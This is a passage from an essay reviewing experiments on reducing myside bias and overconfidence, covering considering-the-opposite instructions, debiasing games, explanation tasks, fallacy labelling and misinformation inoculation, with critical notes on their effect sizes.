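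The reported shifts are far larger than those in the border wall pilot. Heterodox Academy's *Sway* (2026), a leaflet from the academic organisation that helped develop the platform, draws on more than 10,000 pairs of opinions, one given before a chat and one after. Of the students who began at one extreme, 56% ended with a more moderate view, and the share holding extreme positions fell by 23%. But the leaflet reports no control group, and a student at the end of a scale can move in only one direction. If the 23% is relative to the starting share, then for every 56 students who left the extremes, about 33 others moved to them. Some of this movement is probably people answering the same question a little differently the second time.

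Heterodox Academy's *How HxA Members Are Teaching Constructive Disagreement with Sway* reports that about 45% of students say they changed their minds about something related to the topic. Even if the shifts are real, they could come from Guide's questions, from new facts or from meeting a likeable opponent. A more moderate opinion also isn't necessarily more accurate. Patrick Lin, commenting on the announcement of Sway, worried that some disputes have no reasonable common ground.

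*Beyond argumentation* reports two controlled experiments with 5,000 people, in which an AI that prompted users to spell out their supporting arguments moderated extreme views more than an AI that corrected their grammar. Neither experiment tested maps. Cullen has said that he and DiBella plan to add diagrams to Sway that show the argument as a chat unfolds. If they gave the diagrams to a random half of the pairs, they could test whether the border wall result holds for thousands of students and hundreds of arguments.

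## Training people to consider the opposite

The border wall map changed what was on the page. It takes less work to keep the page the same and give readers a question to ask themselves.

The method was a response to how people treat mixed evidence. In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two purported studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each camp found the study on its own side more convincing, and the two camps ended up further apart than before. However, *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) reports that mixed evidence pushes moderate views to extremes only infrequently. The tendency to rate evidence for one's own side as more convincing looks more common, judging by Deans-Browne and Singmann's experiments on political arguments.

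### The same study with the opposite result

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared two instructions for people reading studies. One was to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The other was to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had supported the other side.

Suppose a supporter of the death penalty reads that murder rates rose in states that introduced it. She objects that the researchers ignored other changes in those states. Under the second instruction, she imagines that the same study, with the same flaw, had found that murder rates fell. If she would have overlooked the flaw in that case, she is really objecting to the result.

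Asking people to consider the opposite corrected their bias more than asking them to be fair did. The same was true in a second experiment, which looked at how people test their impressions of someone's personality. For example, someone who wants to know whether a stranger is outgoing may ask about parties and never about quiet evenings at home. The two experiments together had only 150 participants, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

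Lord and colleagues attribute these biases to a failure to think of possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. That would explain why telling people to be fair reduces bias less than asking them to consider the opposite. A reader who already thinks she is being fair sees nothing to correct when told to be fair, but considering the opposite gives her something specific to do.

As with the ratings of political arguments, a double standard is not always a mistake. The question can show the reader that she is applying one, and she then has to decide whether she can defend it.

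Considering the opposite also works for numerical estimates. An anchor is a number that pulls later estimates towards itself, as the asking price of a used car does. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer had experts list arguments against an anchor before giving their own estimates, and the anchor had less effect on them.

### An hour of practice

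All these people considered the opposite because a researcher had just told them to. Training is supposed to make people do it unprompted. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a single training session could have lasting effects. A research agency of the US intelligence services paid for the work. An official commission had concluded that before the invasion of Iraq, American analysts accepted information that fitted the prevailing theory about Iraq's weapons and rejected information that contradicted it.

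The researchers randomly assigned volunteers in Pittsburgh to watch a 30-minute video or play a detective game for about an hour. Both explained several biases and recommended ways to counter them, such as looking for other explanations and for evidence against one's hypothesis. Only the game gave people practice and feedback on their own mistakes. In one type of exercise, a cook replaces three of the usual ingredients in a cake, including sugar with honey, and the cake turns out well. The game teaches players to test whether the honey was responsible by going back to sugar and keeping the other two substitutes, rather than following the temptation to bake with honey again. A second good cake would show that the honey wasn't needed.

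The first experiment targeted three biases, including confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that would support a hypothesis rather than evidence that could refute it. Of the 243 people who completed the session, 196 took another test eight weeks later. Among people who played the game, confirmation bias fell by d = 1.09 immediately and was still down by 0.58 after eight weeks. Among those who watched the video, it fell by 0.38 and was still down by 0.26. A second experiment, on anchoring and two other biases, retested 192 people after twelve weeks. Overall bias was still down by more than d = 1 for both the game and the video.

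In both experiments, people who watched the video learned to recognise and name the biases better than people who played the game. In the first experiment, viewers scored 69 out of 100 on this right after training, while players scored 59. But the players made fewer of the errors, so naming a bias and avoiding it seem to be partly separate skills.

These effects are large, but everyone in the experiments received some training, so we can't tell how much people would have improved just by taking similar tests three times. Random assignment does show that the game beat the video in the first experiment. The game taught three of the six kinds of problem used to measure confirmation bias, and players also improved on the other three. Morewedge and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the training generalises. However, eight weeks later the improvement on the untaught problems was, if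 anything, larger (0.65 against 0.24), which familiarity with the tests might also produce.

The tests also measured something narrower than myside bias. They mostly gave people a hypothesis to check, such as whether honey improves a cake, and people have little reason to be attached to a hypothesis they have just been given.

### A business case without warning

*Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) used an unannounced test to try to answer critics who argue that people trained to avoid a bias do so only when they know they are being tested for it.

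The business school HEC Paris offered its graduate students the detective game as free training in managerial decision making. The same students solved a business case in one of their ordinary classes, and nobody told them it was connected to the game. Of the 290 students in the analysis, 182 had played the game before solving the case and 108 had not.

In the case, each student ran a motor racing team and had to decide whether to race on a cold day. The potential winnings were attractive, but an engine failure would be expensive. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, with no apparent pattern. Another showed the temperatures of races without a failure. Only a student who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold. The case is a disguised version of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

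Withdrawing was the right decision, but 72.2% of untrained students and 58.8% of trained students chose to race. Sellier and colleagues describe the trained students as 29% less likely to make the mistake, but the two percentages give a reduction of 19%. Either way, the trained students decided more accurately, though the difference was modest, since most of them still raced.

The students' written justifications suggest how the training helped. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07. They gave only slightly more arguments against it, 1.23 compared with 1.08, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Some students may have decided first and found reasons afterwards, but if the written reasons reflect how they decided, the training made them less inclined to gather support for their first idea without making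 them noticeably better at thinking of arguments against it.

The students chose their own training dates, so the more careful ones may have signed up early. Trained students scored a little higher on a test of cognitive reflection, though the game could have caused that. The difference in decisions remained after the researchers adjusted for these scores and for grades. It also appeared among 94 students who played within three days before or after the case and who probably differed little in other ways. Of those who had already played, 48% chose to race, compared with 73% of those who had not.

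It is less clear whether the benefit lasted. Of the 57 students who had played at least six weeks earlier, 63% raced, which is 9 percentage points below the untrained group. With so few students, a gap that small could be due to chance.

### How far the training carries

Few researchers have tested whether the training carries over even to a business school case, which is still quite different from a real decision. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found 12 studies that measured bias at least two weeks after an intervention. Only one tested whether people used the training in a different, realistic setting without knowing that anyone was measuring their bias. The reviewers concluded that there was too little evidence that such training substantially helps people make better decisions in real life.

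*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) later combined 54 randomized trials with 10,941 participants in educational settings. On average, training reduced bias by 0.26 standard deviations compared with control conditions. The Pittsburgh effects were much larger, probably in part because they were changes from before to after training, like van Gelder's gains from mapping courses. The reviewers judged every trial to have an unclear or high risk of methodological problems.

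More practice may help. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (2026) describes a semester of training that included practice with rules of reasoning in situations where students often fail to apply them. The trained students showed less bias than students in other philosophy classes on every rule except the one against the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of reds makes black more likely. The differences exceeded 0.80 and lasted up to 16 months. This fits van Gelder's emphasis on practice.

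### A lesson that worked for some writers

A lesson can also harm some people without the average showing it. In *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation*, Wolfe and Britt (2008) asked American students to write about a proposal to make everyone at their university take two years of mathematics. Almost all of them hated the idea. The researchers counted an essay as biased only if it never mentioned the other side, so a heavily one-sided essay could still count as unbiased.

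In the first experiment, with 86 students, half of those who could read as much or as little as they liked wrote biased essays, compared with 27.5% of those told to read enough for a balanced understanding. Both groups looked at most of the arguments on both sides, so the instruction seems to have changed how they used the material. Students told to defend the mathematics requirement left out the other side at least as often as students who attacked it, so the bias did not come only from loyalty to their own opinions. Many apparently believed that a good essay presents facts for only one side.

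For the second experiment, Wolfe and Britt wrote two short lessons. "Know the Opposition" told students to address opposing arguments and explained how, but it had no detectable effect. "More Than Just the Facts" urged students to go beyond facts and did not mention opposing arguments, yet it changed the essays. The 84 students also answered a set of LSAT questions. Among the higher-scoring half, 71% of students who received this lesson mentioned the other side, compared with 45% of those who received no lesson. Among the lower-scoring half, 57% mentioned it with the lesson, compared with 90% without.

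The lesson in argument appeared to help stronger students and harm weaker ones, but some of this difference may come from an unusual set of students who didn't get the lesson. Among them, the weaker students mentioned the other side twice as often as the stronger ones, which is strange, and each of these groups had only about 20 people.

The fall among weaker students may not be a loss either. Most of it came from essays that conceded a point to the other side before rebutting it, and Wolfe and Britt suspect that weaker writers concede too quickly. Mentioning the other side is also weak evidence of fairness, because a writer may collect opposing arguments only to prepare answers to them. Of the students who mentioned the other side, 84% were rebutting it.

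### Passing for an opponent

A harder exercise is to argue for the other side well enough to pass for someone who holds that opinion. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025), 203 people, mostly students, attempted this on topics such as abortion law. The test is named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation.

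The researchers randomly assigned each person to defend their own side or the opposing side and gave them 25 minutes to prepare. Then 151 debated a partner in an anonymous text chat, and the other 52 wrote essays. Other participants judged which arguments were best and who was pretending. Participants had to do well in both judgments to earn the main bonus.

People who argued against their own position moved towards the view they had defended, by 0.91 standard deviations after writing and 0.61 after debating. Two to six weeks later, the shifts were still 0.73 and 0.50. But people who debated for their own side softened a little too, perhaps because they had met the opposing arguments. The effect of switching sides is therefore the difference between those who switched and those who didn't:

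| Extra change from arguing the other side | Right after | Two to six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion, essay writers | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Opinion, debaters | 0.42 | 0.22 (could be chance) |
| Warmth towards opponents, essay writers | 0.55 | −0.15 (could be chance) |
| Warmth towards opponents, debaters | 0.11 (could be chance) | 0.21 (could be chance) |

Writing the other side's case shifted opinions for weeks, though with so few writers the true effect at the later test could be from 0.27 to 1.29. Gamba and colleagues put more emphasis on feelings. Debaters who switched sides still felt warmer towards their opponents weeks later, while the writers' extra warmth had gone. The table provides little evidence that switching sides caused this, because debaters who kept their own side may have warmed almost as much. Debaters and writers are also hard to compare, because the debates took place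 a year before the writing sessions and nobody randomly assigned participants to debate or write.

People who fooled the judges did not change their minds more than the others. Right after the exercise, those who won on both counts had moved slightly less. Skill at presenting an opponent's case seems to be separate from willingness to be persuaded by it, so a teacher who grades the performance learns little about the student's beliefs.

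The experiment does not show why opinions changed. Participants could use any source while preparing, including AI models, so some may have learned new facts. Others may have persuaded themselves as they looked for good reasons. The change is not necessarily an improvement, since the exercise also pushes people away from well-supported views. All participants had also said beforehand that they were willing to discuss the topic, and the most committed partisans may not be.

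### Intelligence and risk analysts

For people whose job is to judge evidence, accuracy matters more than moderation. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 people who assess threats such as floods and terrorism for a European government with 118 master's students. The 71 were more than half of all such analysts in the country. The training took about 40 minutes and used the racing case as an exercise.

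Analysts began with less confirmation bias than students, even on questions unrelated to their work, and both groups improved by similar amounts. The analysts' improvement is encouraging because experts might have had little left to learn. The study had no untrained group for comparison, and the second test came immediately after the training. Even immediately after training, the analysts gave biased answers to at least 35% of the questions. The researchers did not check whether the analysts' actual risk forecasts became more accurate.

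Intelligence agencies have also tried to make considering the opposite part of their working procedure, so that analysts don't have to remember to do it. The best-known example is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it.

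The table can expose evidence that only seems to help. Iraq's efforts to hide its weapons programmes fitted the theory that it still had the weapons, but they would also fit a government that had destroyed its weapons and wanted its neighbours to stay afraid. If the evidence is equally likely either way, it should not change anyone's mind. But marking evidence only as "consistent" or "inconsistent" discards much of the information used in Bayes' rule. Evidence that is twice as likely under one explanation as another may get the same mark as evidence that is two hundred times as likely.

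Risk analysts seldom use debiasing techniques, and Heerma van Voss and colleagues mention controversy over whether the techniques work as one possible reason. In this case the doubts are justified. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared intelligence analysts who had just learned Heuer's method with colleagues who had not. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate. Simple arithmetic helped far more. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging the estimates of several analysts, cut the error by more than half.

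## Asking people to explain or justify what they believe

People told to consider the opposite know where to look for a weakness in their thinking. A friend who has doubts is more likely to ask "How would that work?" or "Why do you think so?" and leave them to notice any weakness themselves. For a few years, psychologists had good reason to hope that asking "How would that work?" could make people's politics more moderate. Larger experiments have mostly failed to show this effect, although trying to answer the question does make people claim to know less.

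### Zippers, toilets and taxes

People tend to think they understand how things work in more detail than they can explain, which is called the illusion of explanatory depth. Most adults would say they know how a zipper works, but many would get stuck trying to explain what the slider does to the teeth. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated the illusion in 2002, in experiments that *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarises. Participants rated their understanding of 48 items, including a zipper and a can opener, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower ratings.

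People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta. Someone who tries to recall the capital of Australia finds out at once whether she can, but someone familiar with zippers may think she understands them until she has to explain step by step how they work. She may also confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that a person who asks "How does this work?" about a Bluetooth speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may also believe they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

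In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) suspected that strong political opinions often depend on people overestimating how well they understand policies. In their first experiment, 198 Americans rated their understanding of six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After explaining two of the policies step by step, they lowered their average rating of how well they understood those two from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale.

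Their positions softened too. Fernbach and colleagues measured extremity as the distance from the middle of the scale, from 0 (neutral) to 3 (strong support or opposition). Among the 87 people who gave their positions both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28, as if 13 in every 100 had moved one point towards the middle. Some may have felt obliged to back down after a poor explanation. The other 111 gave their positions only after explaining, so they had no earlier answer to back down from, and they averaged 1.19.

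The second experiment compared explaining a policy with giving reasons for one's position on it. For example, cap and trade limits total emissions and lets companies buy and sell permits to emit. A supporter asked for reasons can write that polluters should pay, but a supporter asked for an explanation must say what a company does when its permits run out and why total emissions would then fall. Among 112 people, positions softened after explanations and did not change after reasons. A lot of advice about political conversation is based on this contrast, but it was statistically borderline. Fernbach and colleagues report a p-value below .05, but their reported test statistic gives about .051.

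In a third experiment, 92 people either explained a policy or gave reasons for their position on it, and then decided what to do with a 20-cent bonus. Among people with the strongest opinions, those who had given reasons were more likely than those who had explained the policy to donate the bonus to a group campaigning for their side. Fernbach and colleagues concluded that explaining forces people to confront their ignorance, whereas people can give reasons based on values or hearsay without knowing much.

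### Less sure of their knowledge, just as sure of their politics

In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) registered their plans in advance, then repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. People again claimed to understand policies less well after explaining them, but their positions were as extreme as before. None of the key effects was statistically significant, and all but one were so small that the original experiments would have had little chance of detecting them.

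A much larger test found the opposite. *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024) reports three replications with 5,139 people in Hong Kong, carried out after a period of political conflict and with more controversial policies. Positions were more extreme when people set out their understanding of a policy. Perhaps people who have recently lived through a conflict treat a request to explain as an invitation to argue their side.

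*Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion* (Meyers, Turpin and colleagues, 2020) gives more reason to doubt the original contrast. In one experiment, nearly 1,000 Americans explained how an economic issue works, why they held their position on it, or how a helicopter takes flight. The average extremity of their positions fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the fall did not differ detectably between the three groups. Explaining helicopter flight can't have shown anyone a gap in their knowledge of an economic issue such as trade with China. In the next experiment, some people explained an issue and others copied out a passage of text, and neither group's positions softened detectably.

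Meyers and colleagues also had two coders sort the written answers from the helicopter experiment. By one coder's count, 48% of the people told to explain how their issue works did so, while 38% gave reasons for their position. Among people told to explain why they held their position, 43% described how the issue works and 42% gave reasons. The two instructions produced almost the same writing, so telling people to describe a mechanism doesn't guarantee that they will.

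The fall in claimed understanding has held up much better. Explaining something badly seems to expose a gap in people's knowledge of that topic and also to make them feel less knowledgeable in general. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (2023), Meyers, Gretton and colleagues found that people who tried to explain how a zipper works also claimed to know less about how snow forms. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, used ChatGPT to code the quality of people's explanations. The further an explanation fell short of what its writer had claimed to know, the more that person's rating dropped. This held only for items the person had explained.

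That feeling could still be useful if it made people listen. Humiston (2023) tested this in an MIT master's thesis, *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, by giving people a persuasive argument about a policy. Those who had first tried to explain the policy changed their positions less than those who had not, the opposite of what Humiston had predicted. One possible reason is that people feel more committed to a view they have just put into words, though the experiment was not designed to test this.

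Meyers and colleagues are more hopeful. They showed people figures for opinion on an issue, attributed either to economists or to the general public. In three experiments, people who had done a writing task moved further towards the economists than towards the public. The experiment that included a text-copying group found no significant difference between copying and explaining, but the expected pattern appeared when the researchers pooled all 2,862 people from their five experiments. On average, people who had explained something moved 0.30 points towards economists and 0.12 towards the public, compared with 0.20 and 0.21 for everyone else. About half of the apparent gain in respect for experts therefore comes from people moving less towards the public. The pooling also mixes people from separate experiments, so I would give more weight to the comparison with copying.

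People who find they can't explain something may have no reason to soften their position on it. A person who can't explain how a vaccine works has learned nothing about whether it works. Her confidence should hardly change if she believes in it because doctors recommend it, but if she believes in it because she thought she understood the immunology, she has lost a reason and should be less sure. Many political positions probably depend more on values and trust than on an understanding of how policies work, which would explain how people can admit they understand less than they thought and keep the same opinion.

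### Overrating one's own case

People also overestimate how well they can defend a position. In *The Illusion of Argument Justification*, Fisher and Keil (2014) asked 95 Americans to rate how well they could justify their views on 20 controversial topics. The participants rated all 20 in about two minutes, which was too little time to rehearse arguments. They then wrote the best arguments they could on four topics, such as capital punishment or the existence of God, and their ratings fell from 4.40 to 3.72 on a seven-point scale.

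The writers still rated their own arguments too generously. Fisher and Keil showed 36 arguments to other people from the same online pool, who rated them 3.31 on average, while the writers had rated them 4.03. People who cared more about the topics thought they could argue better, but readers did not rate their arguments detectably higher. With only 36 arguments, the study could have missed a small advantage.

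Writing arguments for the opposing side beforehand weakened the link between caring about a topic and confidence in one's case. People still lowered their ratings after writing their own arguments. Part of that drop may be unrelated to the arguments. People often give lower ratings the second time they answer a question about themselves, and Fisher and Keil had no group that rated twice without writing.

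These results seem to conflict with those of Fernbach and colleagues, who found that giving reasons lowered claimed understanding only slightly, and mainly among people who couldn't think of a reason. Fisher and Keil suggest that the results differ because their own topics were more familiar and less technical. The two teams also asked different questions, and a person can discover that her argument for a flat tax is weak without feeling that she understands the tax any less. She can also keep supporting the tax, and Fisher and Keil did not report whether anyone's position changed.

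### How thinking can harden an attitude

A person asked to explain or justify a belief may even end up holding it more strongly. The psychologist Abraham Tesser argued in 1978 that thinking about something can make a person's attitude to it more extreme, even without new information. In an experiment he and Sadler published in 1973, each participant had a likeable or a dislikeable partner. Participants who had time to think about their partner held a more favourable opinion of a likeable one, and a less favourable opinion of a dislikeable one, than participants whom the researchers distracted. They also listed more thoughts that matched their attitude than the distracted participants did, but about as many that conflicted with it.

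Tesser's explanation, as Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) summarise it, is that thinking about something makes a person's beliefs about it more consistent with each other. For example, someone who likes a new colleague may remember that he arrived late and, after thinking about it, decide that he must have been helping somebody. Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011), in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, describe the effect as repeatedly demonstrated and propose that how people judge their own thoughts also contributes to it.

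The evidence is mixed on whether asking people for reasons has the same effect. Crawford and Ruscio found that people who justified their beliefs held them more strongly afterwards. Fernbach and colleagues found no overall change, though positions became more extreme among people whose reasons evaluated the policy, as "it's a fair tax" would. In the helicopter experiment, people who explained why they held their position became very slightly more moderate, as did the other participants.

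### One reason against

None of these experiments on opinions can show whether people became more accurate. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) used general-knowledge questions instead, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Participants chose an answer and gave the probability that it was correct, from 50% to 100%. People are usually overconfident on such questions. In earlier research, only about 75% of the answers people called 90% certain were right.

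In the first experiment, participants answered ten questions in the usual way. For another ten, they wrote down every reason they could find for and against both answers before choosing, which took about three minutes a question. Their confidence matched their accuracy much better when they had listed reasons.

The second experiment separated reasons for an answer from reasons against it. Each of 200 people answered some questions normally. On the rest, they chose an answer and then wrote one reason supporting it, one reason contradicting it, or one of each. Writing a supporting reason made no difference to calibration, probably because people already think of one without being told to. Writing a contradicting reason improved it, though less than the full lists had. Writing one of each improved it only slightly, and that improvement could have been due to chance. In that group, the contradicting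 reason often did little more than qualify the supporting one.

People found it hard to argue against their own answers. Of the 66 who had to give a reason against theirs, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons for it. The improvement was still significant when Koriat and colleagues included those 11. This result fits what Lord and colleagues found when they asked people to consider the opposite. But few people have strong beliefs about the Sabines, and a reason against a cherished belief may be harder to find or easier to dismiss.

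### What a questioning tool should ask

Asking "Why do you believe that?" achieved the least of any request in these experiments. A tool could still use the question to collect premises for an argument map, but most users would only repeat a case they already know. Users who can't think of any reason might lose some confidence, while others might become more attached to their view.

"How would that work?" is better at exposing a gap, provided the user answers it. An AI model could ask again when someone gives a reason instead of a mechanism. It could also ask about a step that matters to the conclusion. The resident who wants to close the nuclear plant might find that she has no idea how the city would replace the electricity, which is more relevant than being unable to explain nuclear fission. The replications suggest she would then claim to know less about energy but want the plant closed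 as much as before. Humiston's result suggests that giving the explanation might also make her harder to persuade if the model then argued with her. Questions may work differently when they come one after another in a conversation, as in the experiments with conspiracy believers described later.

Asking "What is the best reason to think you're wrong?" is the best supported way to improve accuracy, although the evidence comes from trivia questions. About one person in six answered the 1980 version with reasons they were right. Unlike a printed booklet, a chatbot could point this out and repeat the question. It should also ask only for the reason against, because people asked for both tended to let the supporting reason guide their thinking.

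## Naming the rhetorical technique or fallacy

Instead of asking the resident at the public meeting a question, a neighbour could say, "That's a false choice. We could repair the plant." By naming the fallacy, the neighbour shows her the weak point in her case, which a question would leave her to find herself. Everyone else in the hall hears this too, including people with no firm opinion about the plant. Some may have watched a video about false choices the day before and noticed the problem themselves. The main experiments tested onlookers and people warned in advance, so the evidence about the resident herself is mostly indirect.

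### Onlookers at a debate about vaccines

In 2019 the psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch published six experiments with 1,773 people in Germany and the United States. In five of them, participants heard or read a discussion in which a science denier argued against vaccination. The sixth was about climate change. Either nobody replied to the denier, or an advocate for science gave facts on the topic, exposed the denier's technique, or did both.

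In one discussion, the denier insisted that nobody should be expected to take a vaccine that isn't 100% safe. The factual part of the reply described how official laboratories check every batch. The part about technique called the demand an "impossible expectation" and explained that no medical product, including aspirin, can meet it.

Participants rated their attitude to vaccination and their intention to get vaccinated before and after the discussion. The denier did the most damage when nobody replied. With a reply of any kind, attitudes were 0.49 higher and intentions 0.57 higher than with no reply, in units close to Cohen's d.

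| Comparison | Attitude | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Technique exposed or not | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Facts given or not | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Both together or only one | 0.14 (could be chance) | 0.09 (could be chance) |

The figures in the first two rows are smaller than those for any reply because some people in the comparison groups also heard a reply. About half of the people who did not hear the technique exposed heard the facts instead. The slight advantage of exposing the technique and giving the facts together disappeared in the largest experiment, which had 921 participants.

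Exposing the technique worked about as well as giving the facts, and it takes less preparation because deniers use the same five techniques on many topics. Schmid and Betsch list them as fake experts, impossible expectations, conspiracy theories, faulty logic and selective evidence. Replies helped most among the people whom the denier had influenced most. A reply made a difference of about 14 points on a 100-point scale for American conservatives, compared with 5 to 7 for liberals, although the researchers treat this comparison as exploratory. The tone of the reply may matter little, according to *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*.

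An advocate's reply had only a limited benefit. In most of the experiments, the audience still ended up less favourable to vaccination than before. The researchers measured opinions only immediately afterwards.

The experiments also did not test labeling on its own, because the advocate both named the problem with the demand and explained it. Schmid and Betsch checked whether the replies worked by making the denier's arguments seem weaker or by making people more alert to persuasion tactics, and found no evidence of either. The advocate always had the scientific evidence on their side, so the experiments don't rule out that onlookers would be just as willing to follow someone who puts a false label on a good argument.

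### What a straw man costs the speaker

A critic can also misdescribe the argument. If the neighbour had said, "So you want to scrap every machine that's forty years old", he would have attacked a straw man, a distorted version of the resident's view that is easier to refute.

Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, ran three experiments, with 200 people each, on how readers react when a speaker misrepresents an opponent's arguments. Participants read exchanges about which of two charities should get a donation. One speaker gave two arguments for the first charity. The other speaker restated those arguments accurately, distorted them or skipped them, and then gave an argument for the second charity that was the same in every version.

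Readers trusted a speaker who distorted the opponent's arguments less, by 0.35 to 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and rated the reply 0.67 to 0.74 points less reasonable, although nobody in the exchange had pointed out the distortion. The distortion had no detectable effect on how persuasive readers found the speaker or which charity they preferred. Younis suggests that readers judged the speaker's fairness separately from the argument for the second charity, which was equally good in every version.

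Accurately restating an opponent's arguments earned no more trust than not mentioning them. Younis also describes a 2009 study of fictitious political candidates, in which using a straw man helped a candidate only among readers who thought the election was in a distant state. People with little at stake may not read closely enough to notice the straw man.

The loss of trust matters for someone who wants to expose a technique. If Dutilh Novaes is right that people decide whether to trust a source before they weigh its arguments, a careless label could make the next point harder to get across, even if it does no harm in the current exchange.

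### Spotting fallacies without a label

People can often tell that an argument is weak without knowing the name for its flaw. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri (2022), in *Cognitive miserliness in argument literacy*, asked 58 Finnish volunteers to sort short arguments into strong and weak. One weak argument was that petting cats relieves stress, so cat owners must be more easygoing than other people. About two-thirds were unfamiliar with terms such as "straw man", yet the group made few mistakes.

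Halfway through, the researchers told some volunteers to go with their first impressions and others to think carefully. The careful group took longer but became no more accurate. The researchers also tracked the mouse cursor. When people chose the wrong answer, the cursor tended to drift towards the right one first, as if they had partly noticed the problem.

These were clear textbook examples, and the volunteers had no stake in them. Before analysing the results, the researchers had three experts rate every argument, and excluded those that any expert found difficult to assess or on which the experts clearly disagreed. This removed 10 of the 63 arguments written as fallacies, but 28 of the 57 written as reasonable. Software that flags fallacies in ordinary writing would often have to classify arguments like these, and could easily label a reasonable one as a fallacy.

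### Warnings in advance

Psychological inoculation tries to prepare people for misleading messages before they encounter them. Like a vaccine, it exposes them to a weakened example, along with a warning that someone may try to mislead them and an explanation of what is wrong with the example. Older versions prepared people for a particular false claim, while newer ones teach people to recognize a misleading technique in messages on any subject.

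For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five 90-second videos with Google's Jigsaw unit. Each video used harmless, humorous examples to explain one technique: emotional language, incoherence, false choices, scapegoating or personal attacks. In six experiments with about 6,500 Americans, participants watched one of these videos or a video about freezer burn. They then rated ten invented social media posts, each randomly shown in either a manipulative or a neutral version.

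In the first five experiments, the videos improved people's ability to recognise the technique by d = 0.28 to 0.68, with the largest effect for false choices. The effects on judging which posts to trust (0.10 to 0.32) and which to share (0.10 to 0.22) were smaller, and some of them could have been due to chance. When the experiment on emotional language was repeated a year later, all three effects were somewhat larger.

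These results are good for so short a lesson, but they reflect skill at spotting manipulation more than accuracy in judging truth. The manipulative posts were not always false, and a true claim can use loaded wording.

Roozenbeek and colleagues also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, some viewers saw a single headline and picked the technique it used from four options. One such headline claimed that people must choose between better education and tackling street crime. These viewers recognised the technique about 5% more often than similar users who had not seen the advertisement. The effect was just below the minimum the researchers had set in advance as worth detecting.

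Even that small effect is hard to interpret. The viewers had watched at least 30 seconds of an advertisement they could have skipped, so they may have been more attentive than the comparison group. Every headline also contained a technique, so someone who had just learned the term "false dichotomy" and applied it to everything would have scored well on the headlines that offered a false choice.

The effect of a video can last for weeks. In the largest experiment reported by Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, a video about emotional language improved people's ability to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones by 0.30 immediately and by 0.23 after 29 days. A second video on day nine that repeated how to spot the technique raised the later figure to 0.44. A second video that only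 repeated the warning left it at 0.26. The explanation seems to matter more than the alarm. (The paper's discussion also describes the video effects as losing significance within two weeks, which is hard to square with these figures.)

The effect of the game *Bad News*, in which players spread their own misinformation using six common techniques, faded faster. It fell from 0.78 immediately after play to 0.24 nine days later, when it could have been due to chance. This measure was based only on how reliable people found misleading posts.

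### Better judgment or more suspicion

A person who trusts false posts less after training may simply trust everything less. Suppose someone judges 200 headlines, of which 100 are true and 100 are false:

| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 40 | 140 |
| After, if only more suspicious | 60 | 20 | 140 |
| After, if better at telling them apart | 80 | 20 | 160 |

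In both cases, the person believes half as many false headlines after training as before. A test with only false headlines would rate both as equally successful, although the more suspicious person now rejects 20 more true stories and has gained nothing overall.

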